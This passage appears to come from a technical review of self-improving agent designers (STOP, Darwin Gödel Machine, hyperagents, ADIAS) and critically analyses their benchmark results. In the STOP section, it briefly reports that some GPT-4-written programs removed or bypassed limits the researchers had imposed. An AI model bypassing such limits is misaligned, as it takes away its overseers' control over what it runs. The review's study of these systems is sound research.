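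Over ten rounds on five benchmarks for interactive agents, ADIAS beat the strongest of its five rivals by 25.2% on average. Removing the list or the planning based on it lowered performance by up to 40.7%. So a designer can learn from its history after all if someone organises the history well. The rivals included hyperagents, which can rewrite their own designer, and Meta-Harness. A good fixed procedure written by people worked better here than the freedom to change the procedure, though ten rounds is a short time for a rewritten designer to show a benefit.

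*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports a similar result for Meta Context Engineering, whose skills evolve. Meta-Harness, whose designer doesn't change during the search, found a text classification program that was more accurate on average and used fewer tokens of context. However, Meta-Harness may edit more of the agent than Meta Context Engineering does, which could explain the difference.

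### New names for similar designs

El and colleagues also checked whether the designed agents complement each other, so that a user could, for example, send algebra questions to one and geometry questions to another. They compared which questions each agent got right. The agents often succeeded on the same questions, and the evolutionary rule produced more similar agents than the parallel rule did. The cumulative rule produced the least similar agents, but this is only weak evidence that they complement each other, because the similarity measure rises with accuracy and many of those agents performed poorly.

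Between 94% and 96% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 90 agents designed over three runs. On multiple-choice tests, this is weak evidence that the agents varied much, because 90 agents guessing at random among four options would almost certainly get every question right at least once between them.

*ABSTRAL* (2026) reports that language models produce "structurally identical architectures with different vocabulary". Hu and colleagues' "Divide and Conquer Agent" fits this description. It splits a science question into parts and sends them to experts in physics, chemistry and biology, plus a generalist, but the code hands out the parts in order, so the physics expert gets the first part whatever it is about. To avoid such duplicates, ABSTRAL compares designs as diagrams of who passes information to whom, with each role reduced to one of seven types. It requires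 a new design to differ by at least three edits and its set of roles to differ in meaning.

Some of the sameness may reflect what works. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build an agent for a given benchmark. For reasoning tasks, the best results all came from generating many answers in parallel and voting, usually with varied prompts and some code execution. None used the elaborate trees and hierarchies common in the research literature. For software tasks, the best agents were plain loops with a few tools and one reminder to check the work before finishing.

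### Uneven designers and the cost of searching

Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of designer and benchmark, and five beat the human-built baseline on average over three runs. Three of the five won by two percentage points or less. For the reasoning tasks, the baseline seems to be a weak one, a minimal agent with standard prompts.

Agents built by the same designer also scored very differently from one run to the next. On the science questions, agents built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0%. Lu and colleagues trace several of the zeros in their study to agents that didn't save partial answers and lost everything when time ran out. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above ten percentage points, while no human-built baseline had one above 5.3 points.

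However, better models design better agents. Agents built by Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44.3% of the software engineering tasks, and those built by Opus 4.7 solved 60.9%. This improvement came from Anthropic replacing the model, which a search over prompts or code cannot do. Both models date from the first half of 2026, so current models are probably even better designers.

El and colleagues worked out when the search pays for itself. Say the search costs F, and the designed agent costs c per question and answers a fraction a correctly. The corresponding figures for the hand-designed agent are c₀ and a₀. After n questions, the designed agent has cost (F + nc)/(na) per correct answer, and the hand-designed one c₀/a₀. The two are equal at

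n = F / (a·c₀/a₀ − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the search costs $30, both agents cost one cent per question, and the designed agent raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. The search then breaks even on cost per correct answer after 15,000 questions. If the designed agent costs 1.2 cents or more per question, the search never breaks even, because the agent's running cost per correct answer is no lower than the baseline agent's.

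Designed agents tend to cost more to run because they call the model more often. El and colleagues found a break-even point at around 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU with the parallel rule. They found none on the other datasets or with the other rules. Their calculation values a correct answer only at what it costs to obtain, so it undervalues the search wherever mistakes are expensive.

Two papers suggest that many designed agents are more complicated than they need to be. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) confirms that automatically designed teams of agents beat hand-made ones, but finds that a single agent going through the same steps in one conversation does about as well for much less money. In a preliminary test, *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) compared a workflow built by a language model with one agent answering in a single pass. The workflow was 12%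 less accurate on the original tasks and cost several times as much, but it did better on harder tasks made by combining simpler ones, when both had equal budgets. Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mimosa Framework* that the benefit also depends on which model runs the workflow.

A simple remedy is to include cost in the score, because a designer rewarded only for accuracy isn't penalised for extra calls. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes running cost and response time among the goals, and also lets the designer fine-tune the task agents' models. The designer's own instructions stay fixed there too.

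### An improver that works on its own source code

The first well-known language-model system to make the designer's own code modifiable predates all of these. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) appeared a few days after Promptbreeder. Its central component is an improver, a program that takes a piece of code and queries a language model to try to produce a better version. Since the improver is itself code, it can take its own source as input and try to improve it.

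A task consists of a starting solution s and a utility u, which is a function that scores solutions. The improver I takes both, along with the language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

To improve improvers, the system needs a score for them. The meta-utility, written û, is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set D of training tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

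The sum runs over all the tasks (u, s) in D. An improver that turns poor solutions into good ones therefore has a high meta-utility. The recursion is

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

I_{t−1} appears twice on the right-hand side, first as the program that does the improving and then as the text it improves. The language model and û stay fixed.

The main experiments used learning parity with noise. The solver sees strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solver has to predict the labels of new strings. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a simple seed improver, I₀, which asks the model for several improved versions of a program and returns the one with the highest utility.

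In round one, I₀ sends its own source code to GPT-4 with a request for a better version. Suppose GPT-4 returns one program that keeps the three best solutions and develops each further, one that only rewords the prompt, and one that crashes. I₀ runs each program on the parity task, where the program makes its own calls to GPT-4 to write parity solvers. The solvers' average accuracy is the program's score, called its meta-utility. If the first program scores highest, with 66%, it becomes I₁.

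In round two, I₁ receives its own source code. It now keeps three drafts of a new improver and develops each, so it may find an I₂ that the seed would have missed. Any fault in I₁ also affects how it rewrites its own code. The improver itself chooses between drafts, so a rewrite can change how it chooses, and the outer loop accepts the result without checking that it beats the previous version.

### A stronger model and two weaker ones

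With GPT-4, accuracy on new parity problems, averaged across five independent runs, rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, though accuracy in individual runs sometimes fell between rounds. GPT-4 came up with many standard search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. A small share of the programs it wrote removed or bypassed limits the team had placed on them.

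The improvement wasn't specific to parity problems. The team took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five new tasks without further changes:

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (logic formulas) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
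| Maxcut (splitting a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The table covers one hand-picked improver, so the results are closer to a best case than to an average. Still, the improver did better on all five tasks, none of which it had seen before.

With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, the same recursion made average performance worse. GPT-3.5 started ahead, with the seed improver scoring 65% against 61% with GPT-4. Only 12% of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. The changes it proposed were often reasonable but badly implemented.

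One failure shows how a fixed evaluator can miss damage. GPT-3.5 proposed improvers that randomly replace bits of text, with a small probability for each line. A parity solver is short and often escapes damage, but an improver is longer. If each line has a 1% chance of damage, a 10-line program stays intact 90% of the time and a 60-line program only 55% of the time. Meta-utility measures what an improver does to parity solvers, so such an improver can score acceptably and then damage its own code in the next round.

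A second failure stops the process. When most proposed changes do harm, an improver that accidentally returns its input unchanged can look like the best one. Once the system selects it, it returns itself in every later round, so performance stops falling but can't recover. Performance declined more slowly with Mixtral because its edits were mostly harmless, such as better documentation and small changes to prompts.

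Applying an improver to itself produced cumulative gains with one model and cumulative losses with two others, under the same rules and meta-utility. The evidence is thin because it comes from one training task, few rounds and models from 2023. It doesn't establish that the gains or losses sped up from round to round, as in the made-up example of the lengthening prompt, but it does suggest that the quality of the frozen model is decisive. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a bad change can lead to further deterioration. Their system keeps only the current improver, with no archive of earlier versions to return to after a bad round.

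## Agents that rewrite their own designer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave a self-modifying program the archive that STOP lacked and tested it on ordinary software tasks. Three of them, Hu, Lu and Clune, had earlier written Meta Agent Search, which used a fixed designer. The new system replaces that designer with a single coding agent that solves the test tasks and also rewrites its own source code.

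The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. No one can supply such a proof for a program built around a language model. A new tool for running tests, for instance, sounds useful but may make the model perform worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore makes each change without a proof, scores the resulting agent and uses the scores to help select which agents to modify next.

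### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent consists of a frozen model and two tools. One tool runs shell commands. The other shows or overwrites files, but only a whole file at a time. Each of the 80 iterations then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and writes a proposal for one improvement.
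3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the copy on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent with score α and n working children has this weight in the draw for parents:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets about 0.05, so the search still returns to weak agents now and then. This was useful because the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, has two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

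The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has smaller exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, about seven points higher than on the full set. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the gap probably comes from picking the winner on a small sample.

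The changes behind these gains are ones a programmer might make. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the winning agents on other models. The SWE-bench winner, which evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot winner, which had solved its tasks with o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only 1.3 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three of the 225 tasks in each case. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but only the SWE-bench result is convincing.

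### What self-modification added

Three reduced versions show where the gains came from. The Polyglot scores are for the 50-task set, on which the starting agent solved 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest agent changes itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

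With a designer that never improved, the agents' score on SWE-bench still rose from 20% to 39%. Letting each agent modify itself added another 11 points when combined with the archive. Without the archive, self-modification gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

Some of those 11 points may have come from extra spending. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed designer or without an archive cost about $10,000 each for the same number of iterations. An agent that makes several attempts at each task costs more and tends to score higher, whoever designed it.

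The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct measure of whether the designer improved. In the full system, that share was 51.3% (41 of 80), compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) when the starting agent made every change. Self-modified designers evidently broke fewer of the agents they produced. The version without an archive also reached only 32.5%, even though its designers modified themselves, so self-modification alone didn't make designers more reliable.

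### The step that people wrote by hand

This approach depends on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at changing itself, because changing itself is a coding task. The score then measures both skills at once. The assumption fails for other kinds of work, since learning to write better poems, for example, doesn't teach an agent to edit Python.

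Even in coding, the o1 model decides what the agent should change, following a long prompt that people wrote and the agent can't edit. The agent gets better at carrying out o1's instructions, but the process that produces them stays the same. The prompt contains the agent's code, its log, its failed solution and the hidden tests that the solution didn't pass. It also includes a request for one general improvement, phrased as a GitHub issue, and advice from experience, such as a warning against loops that may never end and a note that the agent already picks the right tools without being forced.

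The authors saw no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do its own diagnosis. They used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

### Hyperagents

Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune removed the hand-written step in their next system, built with a largely new team at Meta. The meta agent is now part of the program it edits, and it selects what to change. Zhang and colleagues released the hyperagents paper in March 2026 and revised it in November.

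The first version is minimal. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. Its meta agent has the same two kinds of tools as before, for running commands and editing files, and a one-line instruction, "Modify any part of the codebase", followed by the location of the code. The meta agent also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left, but no advice on how to use them.

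The complete search is short enough to print:

```
archive ← {(a⁰, score of a⁰)}
repeat T times:
    parents ← SelectParents(archive)
    for each parent a:
        a′ ← a.Modify(a, archive)
        s′ ← Evaluate(a′, tasks)
        if a′ still runs: add (a′, s′) to the archive
```

The line containing a.Modify matters most, because there, as in STOP, the program edits itself. The systems that the team compared differ mainly in that line:

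| System | How it makes a new agent from parent a |
|---|---|
| Fixed designer | a′ ← a⁰.Modify(a, archive) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | instruction ← InstrGen(a), then a′ ← a.Modify(a, instruction) |
| Hyperagents | a′ ← a.Modify(a, archive) |

In a system with a fixed designer, the starting agent a⁰ makes every change. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a hand-written diagnosis step called InstrGen. Hyperagents have neither a fixed designer nor a hand-written diagnosis step.

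On coding, the extra freedom made little difference. Over five runs of 80 iterations with the same models, hyperagents reached a median of 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. They also started lower, at 8.4% instead of 14.2%, so the two systems improved by about the same amount. This is expected if coding skill and self-modification skill go together in coding. It also means the hand-written diagnosis step wasn't essential for coding.

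### Paper review and robot rewards

The more interesting tests are outside coding. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the agent writes rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it writes one for a task it hasn't seen, raising the robot's torso as high as possible.

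The team ran every method five times. Each run lasted 100 iterations and covered both domains at once. The table shows median test scores with 95% intervals.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed designer | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
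| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents have the highest median in both columns. Zhang and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant over the first three rivals but not over the hand-customised version. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired runs by the size and direction of their differences. With five pairs, the exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so their p-values below 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or an approximation. The differences are large enough that this hardly affects the conclusions.

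The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format, so the evaluator marked every one wrong. GPT-4o, the model that read the papers, could have guessed some of them correctly. One agent from the middle of a run accepted 94% of papers and was right 52% of the time. An agent can therefore score about 0.5 with almost no judgement, as long as it puts the word "accept" or "reject" in the right place. Roughly 0.5 of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could have come from correcting the format.

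At least one run of the unchanged Darwin Gödel Machine and at least one without an archive also got past the formatting problem and scored above 0.5. Most of their other runs didn't, so the medians are zero. The comparison shows that hyperagents find the formatting fix far more reliably than the rival methods, which is an advantage, but it is much weaker evidence about which method designs the better reviewer.

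The fixed designer is also a weak baseline. The team describes it as a replication of Meta Agent Search, but the original designer had a detailed prompt, a library of hand-made agents and two rounds of self-review. Here the fixed designer has the one-line instruction for the whole run. A person could probably have fixed it by adding a sentence about reading the test results. The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored 0.590, is a fairer test of what people can do. So the editable designer appears to match a competent hand-written one without anyone having to write it.

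The formatting problem affects the robotics scores less. Rewarding height directly, the obvious way to make a robot raise its torso, produces a robot that stands as tall as it can and scores 0.348. That is also the median for the hand-customised version and the top of the interval for both the fixed designer and the version without an archive. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump instead, which requires it to crouch first and temporarily lose height. The gain in score is small, but the behaviour is clearly different, and the search had only scored walking.

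The team compared systems over the same number of iterations but did not equalise spending, as was also the case with the Darwin Gödel Machine. An evolved hyperagent may make more model calls per iteration than the original, up to a time limit.

### Measuring the designer alone

A high-scoring hyperagent may have a good designer, or it may just have inherited a good task agent. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call improvement@k, or imp@k. It takes a meta agent M, a starting task agent A, a search procedure G and a set of tasks T:

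imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max Evaluate(A′, T) − Evaluate(A, T)

The maximum runs over the k task agents that M produces from A and its descendants. M stays fixed throughout, so the measure captures how well M designs task agents, not how well it improves itself. In practice, the team picked the agent that scored best on validation questions and reported its gain on separate test questions.

They applied this with k = 50 to grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems, a domain that no hyperagent had worked on. The agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is how often it agrees with an expert. From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robotics, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most within a few generations. They then removed either the changes to the task agent or the changes to the meta agent from its code history.

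| What the team carried over | Median gain | Gains in the five runs, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

This is the best evidence so far that a program can improve its own designer in a way that transfers to new tasks. The results of the two groups of runs with an evolved meta agent don't overlap with those of the group with no evolved agent, and adding the evolved task agent to the evolved meta agent makes almost no difference. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 in the same test, so its designer agents hadn't learned anything general.

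But the starting grader scored 0.0 because its output was in the wrong format, the same fault the starting reviewer had. A designer that has already learned to check the format in two other domains therefore has a clear advantage. One run that carried over only the task agent reached 0.56, which suggests that a grader does quite well once its output is readable. The experiment shows that evolved designers reliably get a broken agent working, but measuring how much they then improve it would require every condition to start with a grader that already works.

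The team started one search from ProofAutoGrader, a strong grader that other researchers wrote for this benchmark. An evolved meta agent raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 iterations. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the average size of the grading error barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. The gain is useful, but the team reports no matching run with the original one-line designer, so it isn't clear that the evolved designer was needed.

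### What the meta agents built

Zhang and colleagues credit the transfer to tools that the meta agents wrote for themselves without being told to. The simplest is a function that reads the latest test results and adds a summary to the meta agent's instruction. The original one-line instruction did not mention the results, so this function alone may have made a large difference.

Another is a performance tracker, which stores the score of every generation. Once it has ten scores, it subtracts the average of the previous five from the average of the last five. A positive difference is supposed to indicate improvement. In a branching archive, though, consecutive generations often have different parents, so the difference partly reflects which branches the search visited.

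The meta agents also built a memory, a file in which one generation leaves notes for the next. The notes from one run compare several versions of the paper reviewer. Generation 55 was right 63% of the time but rejected too many good papers. Generation 64 was right 61% of the time and was better balanced. Generation 66 accepted nearly everything and fell to 52%. The agent that wrote the notes attributed the drop to words such as "fair" and "recognize" in the new prompt, and planned to combine the strengths of generations 55 and 64.

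Some of this is sound, since the jump in the share of accepted papers from 53% to 94% can hardly be chance. But each accuracy is measured on about 100 papers and has a standard error of nearly five points, so the note that generation 55 has the "best accuracy" reflects noise. Once that note is in the memory, later designers will treat it as fact, so mistaken lessons accumulate along with good ones.

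Meta agents don't always follow written lessons, either. In generation 54, after telling the reviewer to be rigorous had failed to help, a meta agent concluded "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It introduced a two-stage procedure in which the reviewer first lists weaknesses and then decides. The published prompt of the best reviewer also went through a two-stage version, but the last change replaced the stages with lists of criteria. That change also added an instruction much closer to an attitude, "When in doubt, err on the side of rejection".

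One meta agent wrote itself a planning rule to consider fundamental changes when more than five iterations remain, refine what exists when three to five remain, and make only safe fixes after that. The paper presents this as awareness of the compute budget. In a run of 100 iterations, however, the instruction stays the same until the last five, so the rule can't have affected most of the search.

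In robotics, early agents wrote rewards that referred to variables the simulator didn't have. In generation 8, a meta agent helped by adding a list of valid variables, and later generations added examples and typical values to it. Some meta agents also wrote checks for lopsided predictions.

The team didn't test any of these tools separately, so the link between the tools and the transfer result is plausible but unproven. A simple experiment would be to delete the memory from an evolved hyperagent and measure imp@50 again.

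### Do the improvements compound?

If a better designer makes still better designers, a hyperagent that has improved itself in one domain should outperform the original in the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this on maths grading, this time letting the meta agents keep rewriting themselves. After 200 iterations, the runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for those that began with the original. The difference of three questions out of 100 isn't statistically significant.

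Experience helped the evolved hyperagents improve faster early on, but it didn't give them a lasting lead. In the earlier imp@50 test, with their designers frozen, evolved hyperagents had already gained 0.630 from a starting score of zero in 50 iterations. With 200 iterations and designers they could keep improving, the median reached only 0.640, although the best runs went higher.

The authors reply that progress gets harder near the top, so a gain of a few points at 0.6 may be worth more than the same gain at 0.1. That is fair, but there was still some room to improve, since ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the same questions and its descendant scored 0.700. The search was also still producing new methods. As late as generation 168, one run introduced a decision tree for turning a checklist into a grade, which made its grading noticeably more consistent.

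They also report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations in all their settings, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring stay the same. In the introduction to the revised paper, they write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They are more positive in the abstract, where they write that improvements to the meta agent "accumulate across runs".

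The data point to one large improvement to a very crude designer, followed by diminishing returns. They don't settle whether unintended changes compound, because the code can keep changing while the score stays flat, and these experiments didn't track changes that the score doesn't reflect.

### Hyperagents on a small budget

The strongest independent comparison comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose ADIAS system keeps a list of recurring failures. They ran each method for ten iterations, a tenth of what the hyperagents had for paper review and robotics, and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to design the agents and to run them. The benchmarks are all multi-step tasks: handling customers' returns (τ-Bench), text-based household chores (ALFWorld), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld).

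| Method | What it may edit | τ-Bench | ALFWorld | TextCraft | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made agent | Nothing | 75.0 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta-Harness | The whole agent | 43.8 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 40.0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | A set list of components | 56.2 | 78.4 | 35.0 | 57.3 | 42.6 | 53.9 |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its designer | 59.4 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
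| ADIAS | The whole agent | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 78.4 |

A sixth method, which edits only a written guide for the agent, averaged 20.4.

Hyperagents came second on average, largely because of their TextCraft score. On the other four benchmarks they averaged 59.3, while Agentic Harness Engineering, which can't edit its own designer or anything outside its list, averaged 58.6. On τ-Bench and ALFWorld, the hyperagents did worse than a fixed, hand-written agent. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the τ-Bench comparison with four different models, the two methods tied at 68.0.

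Ten iterations may be too few, since the lesson about structured reviewing came at generation 54 in the hyperagents experiments. But for someone with a small budget, these results give no reason to prefer an editable designer to a good fixed one.

Before its first iteration, ADIAS searches the web for public information about the task, such as rules and common mistakes. Hyperagents, as published, have no internet access. Without this search, ADIAS's average on τ-Bench, ALFWorld and TextCraft drops from 88.8 to 72.9. Hyperagents averaged 68.3 on the same three benchmarks, so most of ADIAS's lead on them may come from the search rather than from its designer.

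Jiang and colleagues also replaced their list of failures with a plain archive of agents, scores and logs, and the average dropped to 52.7. On TextCraft, the designer kept rewording the prompts of two high-scoring agents, when the actual fault was that the agent typed "get quartz" instead of "get 1 quartz". Hyperagents also started with a plain archive but did better. Perhaps this is because they had already begun to build their own ways of reading it, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

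Another variant of ADIAS kept the list but always continued from the latest agent, and its average fell to 54.5. The Darwin Gödel Machine lost most of its gains under nearly the same rule. Bad changes do the most damage under such a rule because the next agent has to inherit them.

### Better evidence for the designer

Other successors leave the designer as free as before and change the search around it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that rule and gives the parent more information to use when it rewrites itself.

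In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each change starts from one failed task. The agent could have failed at finding the right file, understanding the problem, making the edit or checking it. Liu and colleagues therefore add two kinds of comparison to help narrow down the cause. In the first, the agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks. If it failed both, the fault is more likely to lie in something the tasks have in common. In the second, it sees how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the differences between the two attempts point to the cause. Neither comparison requires extra testing, because the archive already holds the records.

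Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely. They assume the comparisons are sound, and in a real system a language model still has to interpret them correctly.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with 200 test runs and 24 self-modifications for each method. On a 60-task version of Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2%. On SWE-bench, the gap between the two methods was only three tasks out of 60. The Mendel Gödel Machine's improvements on Polyglot also carried over to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where its agent scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent.

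Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, which makes one of their ablations hard to interpret. When they removed the comparison between branches but kept the comparison between tasks, the Polyglot score was 74.6%, lower than that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither comparison. Either comparing tasks has no effect by itself, or scores vary by several points from run to run. The 15-point lead on Polyglot is probably too large to be chance alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

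### A fixed layer on top

Unlike the work on hyperagents, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) goes back to separate layers and leaves the code that runs the top one unchanged. The lowest layer is the agent that does the task. The middle layer holds the strategy for rewriting that agent, including which earlier version to start from and which new versions to keep. The top layer rewrites that strategy. These layers correspond to P, M and H in Promptbreeder, except that they consist of code and all three use the same frozen model.

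Zhou tested the system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on BALROG, a collection of text-based games. Zhou let the model reason at length when rewriting the agent but not when playing, so that better play had to come from the agent's code. Four of the games showed clear gains, with progress rising by 15.0 percentage points on MiniHack, 25.0 on TextWorld, 33.0 on Crafter and 39.3 on BabyAI. These figures compare the evolved agents with the initial ones, so they don't show what the editable strategy contributed.

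The system gained nothing on NLE, which is based on the very difficult game NetHack. Zhou attributes this to the frozen model being too weak for the game and the scores providing too little information to guide the search. Model weakness had already limited STOP when it used GPT-3.5.

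## How a change to the improver is judged

An improver is good if the prompts or agents it goes on to produce are good, but it can take many rounds to find that out. Most search programs use the score of the next prompt or agent to judge the improver as well. A program could instead follow an improver's descendants for several generations, check now and then whether reward has come in faster since a change, or make only changes that it can prove will help.

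### Credit by inheritance

In Promptbreeder, a mutation-prompt survives when the task-prompt it travels with wins. George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes this kind of inheritance exactly:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait of an operator, such as the number of words a mutation-prompt typically adds to a task-prompt. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next, w is the number of copies a unit leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if units with a high z tend to leave more copies. In the last term, Δz is the average difference in z between a unit's copies and the unit itself, and E means the average over all units.

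The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of rewriting. In a made-up example of a single contest, the winner's mutation-prompt adds four words and the loser's adds none, so the average is two. The winner leaves two copies, one of them changed, and the loser leaves none. Selection alone would raise the average from two to four, so the first term is +2. But hyper-mutation has rewritten the changed copy's mutation-prompt, which now adds only two words. This lowers the new average to three, so the second term is −1.

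The equation records the change in the average but doesn't identify what caused the win. The winner may owe its success to a task-prompt that some other mutation-prompt wrote long ago, and the first term would still be +2. Biologists call this hitchhiking. The rewriting term doesn't depend on winning. If z is unrelated to winning, the covariance averages out to zero over many contests, and any steady tendency in the rewriting moves the average unopposed.

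Both terms cover one generation, so an operator gets no credit yet for benefits that arrive later. Suppose 50 units all start with task-prompts that are 60% accurate. Half of them carry a quick operator, which adds four points in the first generation and nothing after that. The others carry a slow operator, which reorganises the prompt for three generations without any gain and then adds five points in each of the next two. In every generation each unit meets a random opponent, and the winner leaves two copies. With no noise in the scores, this happens:

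| Generation | Accuracy with quick operator | Accuracy with slow operator | Expected share of slow operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 60% | 25% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 6% |
| 3 | 64% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 64% | 65%, if any are left | Probably extinct |
| 5 | 64% | 70%, if any are left | Probably extinct |

The slow operator would have gained ten points and the quick one four, but the slow operator's 0.4% share of 50 units would be only a fifth of a unit. The result depends heavily on how long the slow operator's gains take to appear. If it gained two points in every generation, its share would fall to a quarter, hold steady when the scores were equal, and then rise to about 90% by the fifth generation.

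### How much of a win is luck

Real scores are also noisy. Promptbreeder's best result on school maths was about 84%. If a prompt's long-run accuracy is 84%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/100), or 3.7 percentage points. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of questions has a standard error of 5.2 points.

A child prompt exactly as good as its parent will score higher by chance about 46% of the time. Promptbreeder's best operator succeeded 42% of the time, so an operator that changed nothing could look about as successful. The fair baseline may be somewhat lower, because a parent that has just won a contest was probably lucky, and a prompt beats the higher-scoring of two equally good rivals about 30% of the time. With either baseline, an operator's success rate can reflect how rarely it makes prompts worse as much as how often it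 improves them.

Noise also hides real gains. A child that is truly two points better than its parent will still score lower nearly a third of the time. For a one-point gain to be twice the standard error, each prompt would have to be tested on nearly 11,000 questions. Testing parent and child on the same questions removes some of the noise, because the difficulty of the questions then affects both scores, but a search that keeps reusing a small set of questions will start to overfit them.

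An improver is even harder to judge, because its products also vary in quality. Even if every product were equally good, the program would need about 25 children, each compared with a freshly scored parent, to estimate the average gain with a standard error of one point. Promptbreeder typically produces only a handful of children from a mutation-prompt before replacing it. Agents have the same problem. Zhou cites 2026 evaluations in which automatically evolved agents overfitted badly and sometimes did no better than a plain agent given more computation for each task.

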